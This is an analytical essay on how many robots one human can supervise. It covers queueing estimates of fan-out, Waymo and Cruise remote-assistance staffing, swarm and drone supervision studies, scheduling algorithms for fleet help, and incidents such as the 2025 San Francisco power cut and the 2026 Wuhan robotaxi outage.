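If a robot works alone for 20 minutes (1,200 seconds) and then needs 20 seconds of help, fan-out is 1,200/20 + 1 = 61. One operator can serve all 61 robots only by working every second, and only if the robots need help at perfectly even intervals.

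Operators also need time to switch between robots. After helping one car, an operator has to work out where the next car is and what is happening around it. If this takes 10 seconds, each robot uses 30 seconds of the operator's time, and fan-out falls to 1,200/30 + 1 = 41.

Waiting reduces the number further. Requests come at irregular times, so a second robot will sometimes need help while the operator is busy with the first. In the simplest queue model, the average wait is

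time per request × b ÷ (1 − b),

where b is the share of the time that the operator is busy. The model assumes that requests arrive independently and that some take much longer than others. With 30 seconds per request, the average wait is 30 seconds if the operator is busy half the time, two minutes at 80%, and four and a half minutes at 90%.

To keep the average wait at 30 seconds, the operator can therefore handle only about one request a minute. If each robot sends a request about every 20 minutes, one operator can supervise about 20 robots. The true number is slightly higher because waiting robots send no new requests. With the same robots, switching and waiting have reduced fan-out from 61 to about 20.

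Neglect time is also easy to overestimate. A company can count how often its cars request help, but neglect time ends when performance drops, even if the software doesn't detect the problem. If a car drives into a closed lane after ten minutes and doesn't request help, its neglect time was ten minutes, even if the log shows it running without help for longer.

### Why operators share a pool

Operators who share a pool of robots, as Waymo's do, can serve more robots than operators who each have a fixed set. Suppose ten operators have 20 robots each, with the same times as before. Requests wait 30 seconds on average, and half arrive while the robot's own operator is busy, although some of the other nine are probably free.

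If the ten operators share all 200 robots, a request waits only when all ten are busy. In the same queue model, this happens to about 4% of requests, and the average wait falls to 0.2 seconds.

The company could use this gain to add robots. If it again accepted an average wait of 30 seconds, the ten operators could serve about 370 robots, or 37 each instead of 20. But they would be busy more than 92% of the time, which would be exhausting over a nine-hour shift and leave few of them free to give second opinions.

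Pooling reduces operators' local knowledge, since an operator who always supervised the same 20 cars would soon know about the roadworks on their routes. Few operators may be qualified to answer a rare type of request, so the pool for it may be small. The calculation also fails when requests are not independent, for example when a power cut stops a hundred cars at once.

Some spare capacity is probably worth paying for. Whetten and colleagues had 48 people search simulated buildings for explosives, either alone or in pairs. In the simpler version, with six robots, people working alone actively controlled an average of 3.5 robots and found 5.0 bombs, compared with 2.2 robots and 3.6 bombs per person in the pairs.

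Whetten and colleagues conclude that a lower fan-out does not always mean worse performance. The bomb counts support this only weakly, because the drop from 5.0 to 3.6 could be due to chance (p = 0.19) but, with so few participants, could also be real. A harder version with 14 robots, in which participants also had to answer questions from a "commander", provides better support. Members of pairs answered 42% more questions than people working alone and reported 27% less time pressure, so they had attention to spare. In a fleet, supervisors might use that attention to notice an error that no robot has flagged.

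### Staffing at Waymo and Cruise

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. This overstates each agent's share, because some of the cars are charging, being cleaned or parked. But the 70 agents include the senior team, whose members may have little time for ordinary requests, which would leave more cars for each of the other agents.

The distance the fleet covers gives a better idea of the agents' workload. According to Waymo, its cars drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. If they averaged 15 mph, about 1,600 cars were moving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. There were about 34 rides for each hour an agent was on duty, so agents can't have spent more than about 106 seconds on the average ride, even if they were never idle.

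Neither ratio measures fan-out, the number of cars one agent can handle, because Waymo hasn't published how busy its agents are. If answering a request takes 20 seconds, an agent who was always busy could serve 43 cars that each drove unaided for 14 minutes between requests. The cars may request help much less often, leaving most agents waiting for work.

Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that has since left the robotaxi business, had more staff per car in 2023. In November of that year, The New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, replied that the cars got remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. Cruise told CNBC that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

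These figures are compatible because the 1.5 workers per vehicle included many operations staff besides the remote assistants on duty. An assistant with 15 cars that each needed help 2% of the time would be busy 30% of the time, and one with 20 cars at 4% would be busy 80%. The queue model suggests that, at the 4% rate, Cruise could not have given each assistant many more cars without long waits for help.

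The increase from 15 or 20 cars per assistant to Waymo's 43 may not show progress, because the two companies may have counted cars differently. Waymo's figure falls to about 23 if only moving cars count.

### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA's OFFSET programme tested whether one person could direct a very large group of robots. It sent drones and small ground vehicles into mock towns to find hidden objects and deal with simulated enemies. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes one team's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. On the main test days the swarm had more than 80 real vehicles and between 30 and 125 simulated ones.

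The commander sat in a room without a view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a 3D model of the town. The team had prepared a mission plan, which the commander could start in stages. The commander could also order surveillance of a building, and software would choose suitable vehicles nearby and plan their routes. Drones with low batteries flew back by themselves. In an Oregon State University article, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

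The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. On a scale of 0 to 100, they counted 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% were in that range, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. Adams said in Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that commanders crossed the threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time, and still completed their missions.

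Adams and colleagues also asked the commanders to rate their own workload about every ten minutes. From 12 to 14 November, the average rating for each shift was between 35 and 37 out of 100, which agrees with the finding that overload was rare.

The biggest weakness is that the researchers did not measure visual workload. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so they used an average value from a model of a different supervision task. That value could not rise when the display became crowded, and a crowded display seems the most likely way for a hundred robots to overwhelm a supervisor. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, and they replaced its missing readings with random values from a typical range.

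The exercise shows that one trained expert can direct a hundred robots, but there were only two commanders, and both had helped to develop the system. Many other team members watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and walked through the launch area to "revive" drones that the simulated enemy had disabled.

### A limit near ten drones

A newer experiment found a much lower limit. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced drone pilots to supervise simulated building inspections in seven-minute tests with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The drones carried out the inspections on their own. The pilots watched a 3D model of the site through a headset, changed routes to improve coverage, and took manual control when a drone lost its GPS position or came close to a collision.

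The researchers paused each test three times, hid the display and asked the pilots questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. They scored the answers from 0 to 1. The pilots also rated their workload from 1 to 10.

| Measure (average) | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drones' status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
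| Workload | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Xu and colleagues put the limit at around ten drones per pilot and consider five to ten practical. With more drones, pilots stopped trying to improve the routes and mostly reacted to alerts. One licensed pilot said that five would be comfortable, ten would be pushing it, and 15 was only for a simulator.

Their fan-out estimate also came to about ten. From trial runs and the planned rate of events, they calculated that each drone would need attention every 263 seconds, for 24.8 seconds on average. Dividing 263 by 24.8 gives 10.6. There is no need to add 1, because the 263 seconds run from one request to the next and already include the interaction time. They call 10.6 an upper bound because real flights would have delays, poor video and greater risks.

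The experiment's agreement with the estimate is only limited support for it, because the experiment suggests different limits depending on the goal. Operators' awareness of the drones' status fell sharply between 5 and 10 drones and hardly at all after that, so a company that cared mainly about safety could reasonably set the limit closer to 5. But total output was still rising at 15 drones, which together inspected about 480 points, compared with about 380 for 10 drones.

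Output per drone may have dropped because of the small site rather than the pilots. The site had only 532 points, so 15 drones had covered about 90% of it and were running out of work. With six pilots and three fleet sizes, the study can show that supervision gets harder as the fleet grows, but not exactly how many drones one pilot can supervise.

### Why the numbers differ

These numbers are hard to compare because the people were doing different jobs.

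| Source | Robots per person | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Whetten and colleagues | 3.5 under active control | Guides robots through buildings, often by hand |
| Xu and colleagues | 5–10 | Keeps track of every drone and sometimes flies one |
| Waymo | About 43 in the fleet | Answers requests and watches no car continuously |
| Adams and colleagues | More than 80, plus simulated ones | Gives orders to groups of robots |

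An operator can usually steer only one robot at a time by hand, so fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, depends on how long the others can run unattended. An operator who has to know the state of each robot is limited by attention and memory. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in a 2004 experiment by Olsen and Wood, who proposed the fan-out measure, the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. The number depends heavily on the task.

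An operator who gives orders to groups of robots largely avoids both limits, because one order can move 20 robots as easily as two. *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to 80 simulated robots. The operator can add or cancel a mission, change its deadline or priority, or assign particular robots to it, and software plans the rest. In the paper's example, the robots completed 30 tasks made up of 450 subtasks, which the operator did not have to assign individually.

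This doesn't transfer well to robotaxis. Cars in a fleet work independently, so one order would seldom help 20 of them. Losing a robot also matters much less in a military exercise, where another can take over its task. A stuck robotaxi may have a passenger inside and traffic behind it, and sending a second car doesn't clear the road.

Waymo's ratio can instead be high because its agents don't have to know what most of the cars are doing. This saves a great deal of labour, but the ratio measures how many cars' requests for help one agent can answer. It isn't evidence that an agent could watch 43 cars and catch their unflagged errors, and the FleetScape results suggest that nobody could.

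### How software chooses which robot gets help

When several robots need help, someone has to decide which comes first. The simplest rule is to handle requests in the order they arrive, but then a self-driving car blocking a fire engine may wait behind one with a dirty camera. People can choose the order themselves when there are few robots, but with many they can't check each one before choosing.

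In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) trained software to predict which robot a person would choose if they had time to look at them all. The software scores each robot based on its current state, then converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, the function neural networks use for confidence scores. For example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%.

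The software learns the scores from a person's choices among four robots, which is few enough to watch at once. Each choice shows only that the person considered one robot more urgent than the other three, which may also have needed help. In a simulation with 12 robots and a software user whose true preferences were known, this method picked the right robot 79% of the time. A simpler method, which assumed that any robot the user hadn't chosen didn't need help, was right 32% of the time.

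Twelve people then used the system to guide 12 robots through a video game with hazards. The robots did significantly better when the software chose which one the person controlled than when the person chose (p < 0.001), and people found the task easier. An earlier version only highlighted the suggested robot and left the choice to the user, but people found this confusing and preferred automatic switching.

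A system trained this way also copies people's bad habits. Participants in the eye-tracking study of robot supervisors looked less often at idle robots than at moving arms. If operators choose robots in the same way, the software will learn to neglect a robot that is idle because it is stuck. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that when a user's judgement is poor, their method can at best match it.

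Fleet-DAgger, the system by Hoque and colleagues, prioritizes robots by their condition instead of by a person's past choices. At each step, the software gives every robot a priority score and sends any free person to the robot with the highest score. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free. In the version that worked best, robots that can't continue come first, followed by those whose software is uncertain, and then those at high risk of getting stuck. Each person stays with a robot for a minimum time to prevent constant switching.

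To compare such rules, Hoque and colleagues introduced a measure called return on human effort:

(people ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time).

Suppose 10 people and 100 robots complete 2,000 tasks, each worth one point, with 199 units of human time. The return is 0.1 × 2,000 ÷ 200 = 1. If the robots complete the same tasks with 99 units of human time, the return doubles to 2.

Tests of the rules used 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four, and turning a cube in a robot hand. The best rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. But the supervisors were trained programs, which don't get tired or need time to understand a new scene.

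In a test with two real people and four robot arms pushing blocks, the same rule did only slightly better than the alternatives. Hoque and colleagues suggest that human inconsistency was partly to blame. When two pushes are equally good, people sometimes choose one and sometimes the other, so the software becomes uncertain in situations where it doesn't need help.

The measure also has to fit the setting. The best rule in the simulations at first left stuck robots where they were, because people could teach the fleet more by guiding robots that were still moving. This is sensible in a simulator, but a company can't leave a car stopped in traffic because guiding another car would teach the fleet more. The formula accounts for such harm only if the reward includes a large enough penalty for it.

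Another approach is an index policy, which gives each robot a number based only on its own state and directs human help to the robots with the highest numbers. This is faster to compute than a plan for the whole fleet. If 20 robots can each be in 10 different states, the fleet has 10²⁰ possible states, too many to plan for individually, whereas an index policy needs only 20 separate calculations.

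One simple index for deciding which machine to help first is the penalty for a minute's delay divided by the number of minutes needed to help. Suppose a stuck delivery robot adds 1 penalty point a minute and takes 10 seconds to free, while a blocked car adds 3 points a minute and takes 60 seconds. The index is 6 for the robot and 3 for the car. Helping the robot first gives a total penalty of about 3.7 points, compared with 4.2 for helping the car first, even though the car's problem is more serious.

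This rule assumes that a waiting robot's situation stays the same, but a car may be about to run out of room to stop safely. Hoque and colleagues cite work by Dahiya and colleagues that treats the problem as a "restless bandit", a mathematical model in which each robot's state can change whether or not anyone helps it. A common index for such problems measures how large a penalty the model could place on helping a robot now before helping stopped being worthwhile. The index is higher when delay would make things worse and lower when the robot will probably free itself.

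None of these methods helps much with unflagged errors, because a car that makes one gets a low priority. Better scheduling shortens the wait for robots with known problems, but may draw the supervisor's attention away from robots whose problems haven't been detected.

### How corrections reduce later demand

Each time a person helps a robot, the whole fleet can learn from it. In Fleet-DAgger, the software pairs what the robot sensed with what the person did and adds the pair to a shared set of examples. It then retrains the control policy that all the robots use, so in a fleet of 100, correcting one robot can prevent requests for the same help from the other 99.

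In the simulations, the robots' performance improved faster than the total amount of human help grew, so the return on human effort rose over time. The evidence from people is weaker. Swamy and colleagues also retrained their robots on the participants' corrections, but robots trained on data from assisted choice did only slightly better than those trained on data from manual choice, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59).

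Learning may also explain why unusual static obstacles now account for a much smaller share of Motional's remote interactions. But agents may not be able to serve more cars as a result, because the robots learn the easy cases first and the remaining requests tend to be harder. Suppose neglect time doubles from 20 to 40 minutes, but the average request takes 60 seconds instead of 20. Fan-out falls from 61 to 2,400/60 + 1 = 41, even though the robots need help half as often. Companies may also use better software to enter new cities, where unfamiliar scenes increase the demand for help again.

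If a company added a wrong answer like the Austin agent's "No" to its training data unchecked, the whole fleet could learn to pass stopped school buses. Someone should review the answers with the most serious consequences before the software learns from them, and the company has to include that time in its staffing plans.

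## What happens when many robots need help at once

A shared pool of operators works well as long as robots need help at different times. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends a request about every 20 minutes, and each answer takes an agent 20 seconds. The fleet then sends about 150 requests a minute, enough to keep 50 agents busy. If the requests are independent, the total rarely rises above 190 a minute, which about 63 agents could handle. A company with 70 agents on duty, as Waymo had in February 2026, would seem to have enough.

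Suppose a power cut leaves 1,000 of those cars among dark traffic lights, and each needs 20 seconds of attention after every 40 seconds of driving. (This is an illustration, not an estimate of any real event.) Helping those cars alone without delay would occupy 1,000 × 20 ÷ 60 ≈ 333 agents. Seventy agents can answer only 210 requests a minute, so each car would get help about every five minutes. At any moment, 70 cars would be getting help, about 140 would be driving, and about 790 would be stopped in the street, waiting.

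A network failure, a large event or a software fault can cause the same kind of surge. Slow answers can also create more requests, because a car waiting at a junction blocks the cars behind it, which may then request help too.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns, but a car may still request confirmation from a remote assistant before it goes. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and it had worked in smaller outages.

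A car that has asked for confirmation waits until somebody answers. In a filing to the state utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It said the cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited.

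The city's account is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the emergency, fire and police departments. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First signs of dark traffic signals | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
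| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Emergency dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline | SFMTA |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation surge | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher asks Waymo to remove a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
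| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city gets more reports of robotaxi incidents than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

The city's records suggest that the trouble began before 5 p.m. A fire crew was blocked at 2:20, but that one incident doesn't show that requests were already piling up. Between 2 p.m. and midnight, the city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency.

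Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director, told city supervisors that the late surge resulted from the scale of the blackout combined with the cars' cautious approach to fully dark junctions, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A company statement in City AM's *Waymo's Black Mirror moment raises questions for London launch* adds that the power cut affected local connectivity, which delayed some answers. Darkness may also have made the junctions harder to interpret after the sun set shortly before 5 p.m., though this is speculation.

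These reasons don't fully explain what happened. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all those crossings had happened within one hour and each had taken 20 seconds of an agent's time, about 39 agents could have handled them. So the requests probably took much longer than 20 seconds, or only a few agents were qualified to answer them, or poor connections slowed the agents down. Cars stuck in gridlock may also have sent other kinds of requests. Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of requests or the number of agents on duty that evening, so it's hard to tell how many more agents the company would have needed.

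### How long the cars blocked the streets

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. 829 cars made these stops, about two each, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes them as more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on. Roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, a Waymo spokesperson told KQED. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a traffic jam.

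At two minutes each, the stops add up to at least 53 hours. The real total could be several times higher. At a March 2026 hearing, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). The longest delays in the city's records are 40 minutes for the ambulance and 41 minutes for a public transit vehicle.

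Waymo was also hard to reach. Dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to its first-responder hotline, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. A California law that was due to apply from July 2026 requires an answer within 30 seconds. Earlier, in June 2025, five calls had received no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

Firefighters who find a robotaxi in their way first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the remote staff can't move the car either, a firefighter may have to get in and drive it. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved during the power cut, but the city documented at least four such incidents.

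### Losing the connection in Wuhan

Most of the stranded cars in San Francisco were probably still connected but got no response to their requests for help, whereas robotaxis in Wuhan, China, apparently lost their connection.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on main roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan, some of them in fast lanes, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited by The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a traffic officer said there were at least 100 cars. Police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

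Police blamed a suspected system failure. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who thought a communication failure between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. A later commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states, without giving evidence, that the lost link triggered a "minimal risk strategy" and that the cars stopped where they were. However, one passenger heard an automated message about a "network issue".

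That passenger, a man named Lu, spent nearly two hours in a car on the city's Third Ring Road while trucks passed on both sides. He called the help number on the car's screen, but the system disconnected him each time, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. He could have opened the doors but thought the traffic made it too dangerous to get out. Lu told Wang that the car pulled off the main carriageway only after the emergency call system responded. If so, the car could still drive and could perhaps have pulled over at the start.

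### Why a stopped robot can be the hazard

A driverless car typically exchanges short status messages with its operator's servers. If the messages stop for longer than a set time, the software treats help as unavailable. The car's cameras, lidar, steering and brakes still work, so it should be able to find a shoulder or a space at the kerb, check the lane beside it, signal and pull over. That would be a good minimal risk condition. Stopping in the lane makes sense mainly when the fault affects the sensors or the steering, because changing lanes would then be more dangerous than stopping.

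On a fast road, a stationary car is dangerous even with its hazard lights flashing. A driver at 50 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 75 metres to stop. If a truck ahead hides a stopped robotaxi until the driver is 60 metres away from it, the driver hits it at about 30 mph.

Stopping in the lane might be an acceptable response to a rare fault in one car. When the same rule stops 100 cars within minutes, it can close several main roads and block the crews sent to clear them. Similarly, returning home is sensible when one drone loses its link, but if 50 lose it together, they may all converge on the same landing site.

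Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April and had returned to three districts by 3 August, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences and barred companies from adding cars to their fleets. A draft national standard would require a driverless car to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance by itself.

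### Crowds and floods

Many cars can also get stuck without any technical failure. After fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026, crowds and unexpected road closures trapped Waymo cars for so long that some ran out of battery. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) puts the number at around a dozen, while The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports dozens. More remote assistants would have made little difference, since they can't clear a traffic jam or tow a car with a flat battery.

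On 18 November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after cars stopped in flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Earlier in the year, the company had recalled its cars because they might drive into deep water. Stopping is safer for the passenger, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction still blocks other road users.

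### NHTSA's letter on first responders

Four days after the fireworks, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). His letter lists cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

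The letter doesn't name companies, dates or places. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes Waymo as its unmistakable target. One incident that fits the letter's description happened in Austin on 1 March, when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, as KQED reports.

More staff would solve only some of these problems. A car that blocks an ambulance while it waits for an answer might move sooner if more agents were on duty. But a car that drives past flares into a fire scene has probably made a mistake without requesting help, so extra agents waiting for requests wouldn't catch it.

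Morrison calls the inability to respond properly a "functional insufficiency", a safety engineering term for a system that isn't capable enough even though nothing in it has broken. He also rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", a view supported by the average of 507 calls a day that San Francisco's fire department alone receives. NHTSA planned to meet the developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety concerns.

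### Which remedies would help

The quickest way to shorten a queue is to send fewer requests. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context, so they send fewer requests about dark traffic signals. If this cut requests by 90% in the 1,000-car illustration, the fleet would need about 33 agents instead of 333.

The risk is that some of the confirmations were useful. If one crossing in 1,000 would have been dangerous without an agent's check, removing the check from 7,000 crossings would produce about seven dangerous ones. Waymo could estimate the risk from how often its agents told a car not to go, but it hasn't published that figure. The fix also applies only to dark signals, so it would do little about cars that stop for floodwater or rubble.

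Reserve staff could help with almost any kind of request, but in the illustration a company would need 263 extra agents, who would have little to do on most days. It could instead train other employees to step in, but they would have to start within minutes, since Waymo suspended its service less than an hour after the surge began. A new internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals should give more warning. Waymo's incident-response manager, Sam Cooper, told the supervisors that the company had improved its staffing for major incidents, but couldn't say how many people it had added.

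A national pool of agents makes a local emergency easier to handle, because agents can switch from quiet cities to the affected one. It helps much less if a software fault affects every city at once. The hotline for first responders also needs its own reserve of staff, or firefighters will have to wait even when agents are available to help the cars.

With a fleet-wide command, one person can direct hundreds of cars at once. During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. But Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. The order in which the cars move therefore matters, and an agent who sees one car at a time may not notice that the car in front has to leave first.

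The city also wants its "avoid the area" messages to go directly into Waymo's software, but Cooper would not commit to this at the hearing. On the evening of the power cut, dispatchers sent two such messages about the fire, at 5:32 and 5:37, and still had to call at 5:43 about a car in the way. Sending the messages directly seems worth doing, provided that each one covers a limited area and expires, because a mistaken command could otherwise stop a whole fleet. Each car still needs a safe rule of its own, because commands can't reach cars that have lost their connection.

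Some cars will always need a person to fetch them. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, estimates that resolving a robotaxi delay takes about 20 minutes on average, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarizes a Fast Company investigation. At that rate, 62 retrievals would take one crew about 21 hours, or ten crews about two hours. They would take longer in gridlock, so crews should be spread around the city before the streets fill up. The supervisors also discussed paying delivery workers from companies such as DoorDash to help. These workers might arrive sooner, but without training they could do little for a car that has to be driven away.

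Koopman thinks Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars started having trouble. He told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Waymo says in its defence that it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that PG&E's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. Both points are fair, especially as the blackout had also disrupted public transit.

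Waymo could have stopped accepting new rides and let passengers finish the ones in progress. Had it done this at 3 p.m., when it was already sending some cars back to the depot, most of the others could probably have parked before requests for help surged at 5. By 5:55 it was too late to prevent the worst of the disruption, since cars still had to leave through dark junctions and the city's reports peaked over the next two hours. An early pause loses some fares and inconveniences some riders, but delaying an ambulance is much worse. The company could set the trigger in advance, such as twice the normal number of requests for ten minutes, so that nobody has to make the decision under pressure.

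No company can suspend its service before an earthquake, which could cut power, damage the mobile network and block roads within a minute. Cars would then have to get out of the way using only their onboard systems. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle this. San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them.

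## What changes when the on-site operator is removed

During the San Francisco power cut, police and firefighters had to move at least four Waymo cars because nobody from the company was inside. A safety driver could have driven each car away in seconds, and wouldn't have needed a remote assistant's answer to cross a junction where the traffic lights were out. Companies remove on-site operators to avoid paying for one per robot, but a remote assistant can't do everything that a person on site does.

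### The tasks of an on-site operator

| Task | Person in or beside the robot | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Catch an unflagged error | Possible if the person is paying attention | Possible only if the assistant is already watching |
| Take over within a second | Yes, with a pedal, a wheel or a stop button | No |
| Check for injured people after a crash | Can look under the robot, ask questions and give first aid | Can use the cameras and microphones, and call an ambulance |
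| Speak to police | Face to face | By phone or through the robot's speaker |
| Move a disabled robot | Can drive it, push it or pull out whatever is blocking it | Can help only if the robot can still move |

Speaking to police is the easiest of these tasks to do remotely, provided someone answers the phone. Calling an ambulance is also easy, since it takes only a phone and the car's location.

A remote assistant who answers requests cannot take over within a second, because they are usually watching another car, or none, when the error begins. Even someone already watching with a stop button would lose time to latency.

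An on-site operator also notices things the robot has no sensor for, such as a burning smell or a passenger who has stopped responding. Motional's agents, who get no sound or pictures from the cabin, might not learn of a sick passenger until someone complained that the car was still at the kerb.

### Search robots with and without an operator

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, measured what a human operator adds to a team of search robots. They ran a controlled comparison of 12 real missions at a test site in Brisbane, Australia. In six missions, an operator in a building on the site could direct the robots or steer them by hand. In the other six, the robots explored by themselves. The study also included four earlier hour-long missions in caves, all with an operator, for a total of 16 real missions.

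Each mission lasted 30 minutes and used three or four robots, some on tracks and some on four legs. The robots had to find 16 objects, such as ropes, drills and a mannequin representing a survivor. Their detectors raised many false alarms, so in both conditions the operator checked every find before submitting it for a point.

| Measure | With an operator directing | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
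| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9.5 km | 8.3 km |
| Average time to the first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from a detection to the operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |

The operators helped only a little, and they steered by hand for only about two minutes per mission. Mostly they sent robots to promising areas or through narrow gaps. On one course, robots working alone got stuck at a gap that an operator had helped the other team through. On an easier course, the robots alone found all 16 objects four minutes sooner than the team with an operator. Directing robots also took time, which probably explains why operators were slower to check what the robots had found.

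The rules may exaggerate the operators' contribution. When the robots worked alone, the operator could not correct a wrong label or position, and one operator said such corrections had earned him at least one point in a mission he directed. Mission order may also have affected the results, because each operator directed the robots first and then watched them explore the same course alone. He may have checked finds faster the second time because he had already seen the objects. Only two people took part, each with about 100 earlier runs, and a difference between two safety events and three could easily be chance.

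The study also can't show what happens without an on-site operator, because it never removed one. A safety observer with an emergency stop followed every robot in both conditions. In one operator-directed mission, an observer stopped a robot as it tried to climb a steep ramp, before it could fall. One operator told Robinson and colleagues that he left worrying about safety to the observers and would have been more stressed without them. A company that removes these observers can't assume its remote staff will keep working as well, since the staff will have more to watch for.

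Human help can also go wrong. The same interviews describe an earlier cave run in which the operators lost confidence in the software, took control and caused the robots to roll over, damaging them.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then moved forward again and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

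Cruise explained the second movement in a recall filing that November. The car's collision-detection software had classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over out of traffic. That would have been a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition after a light knock from another vehicle. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that a side camera had the woman's lower legs in view, but the software did not classify or track them, so the car in effect treated its path as clear.

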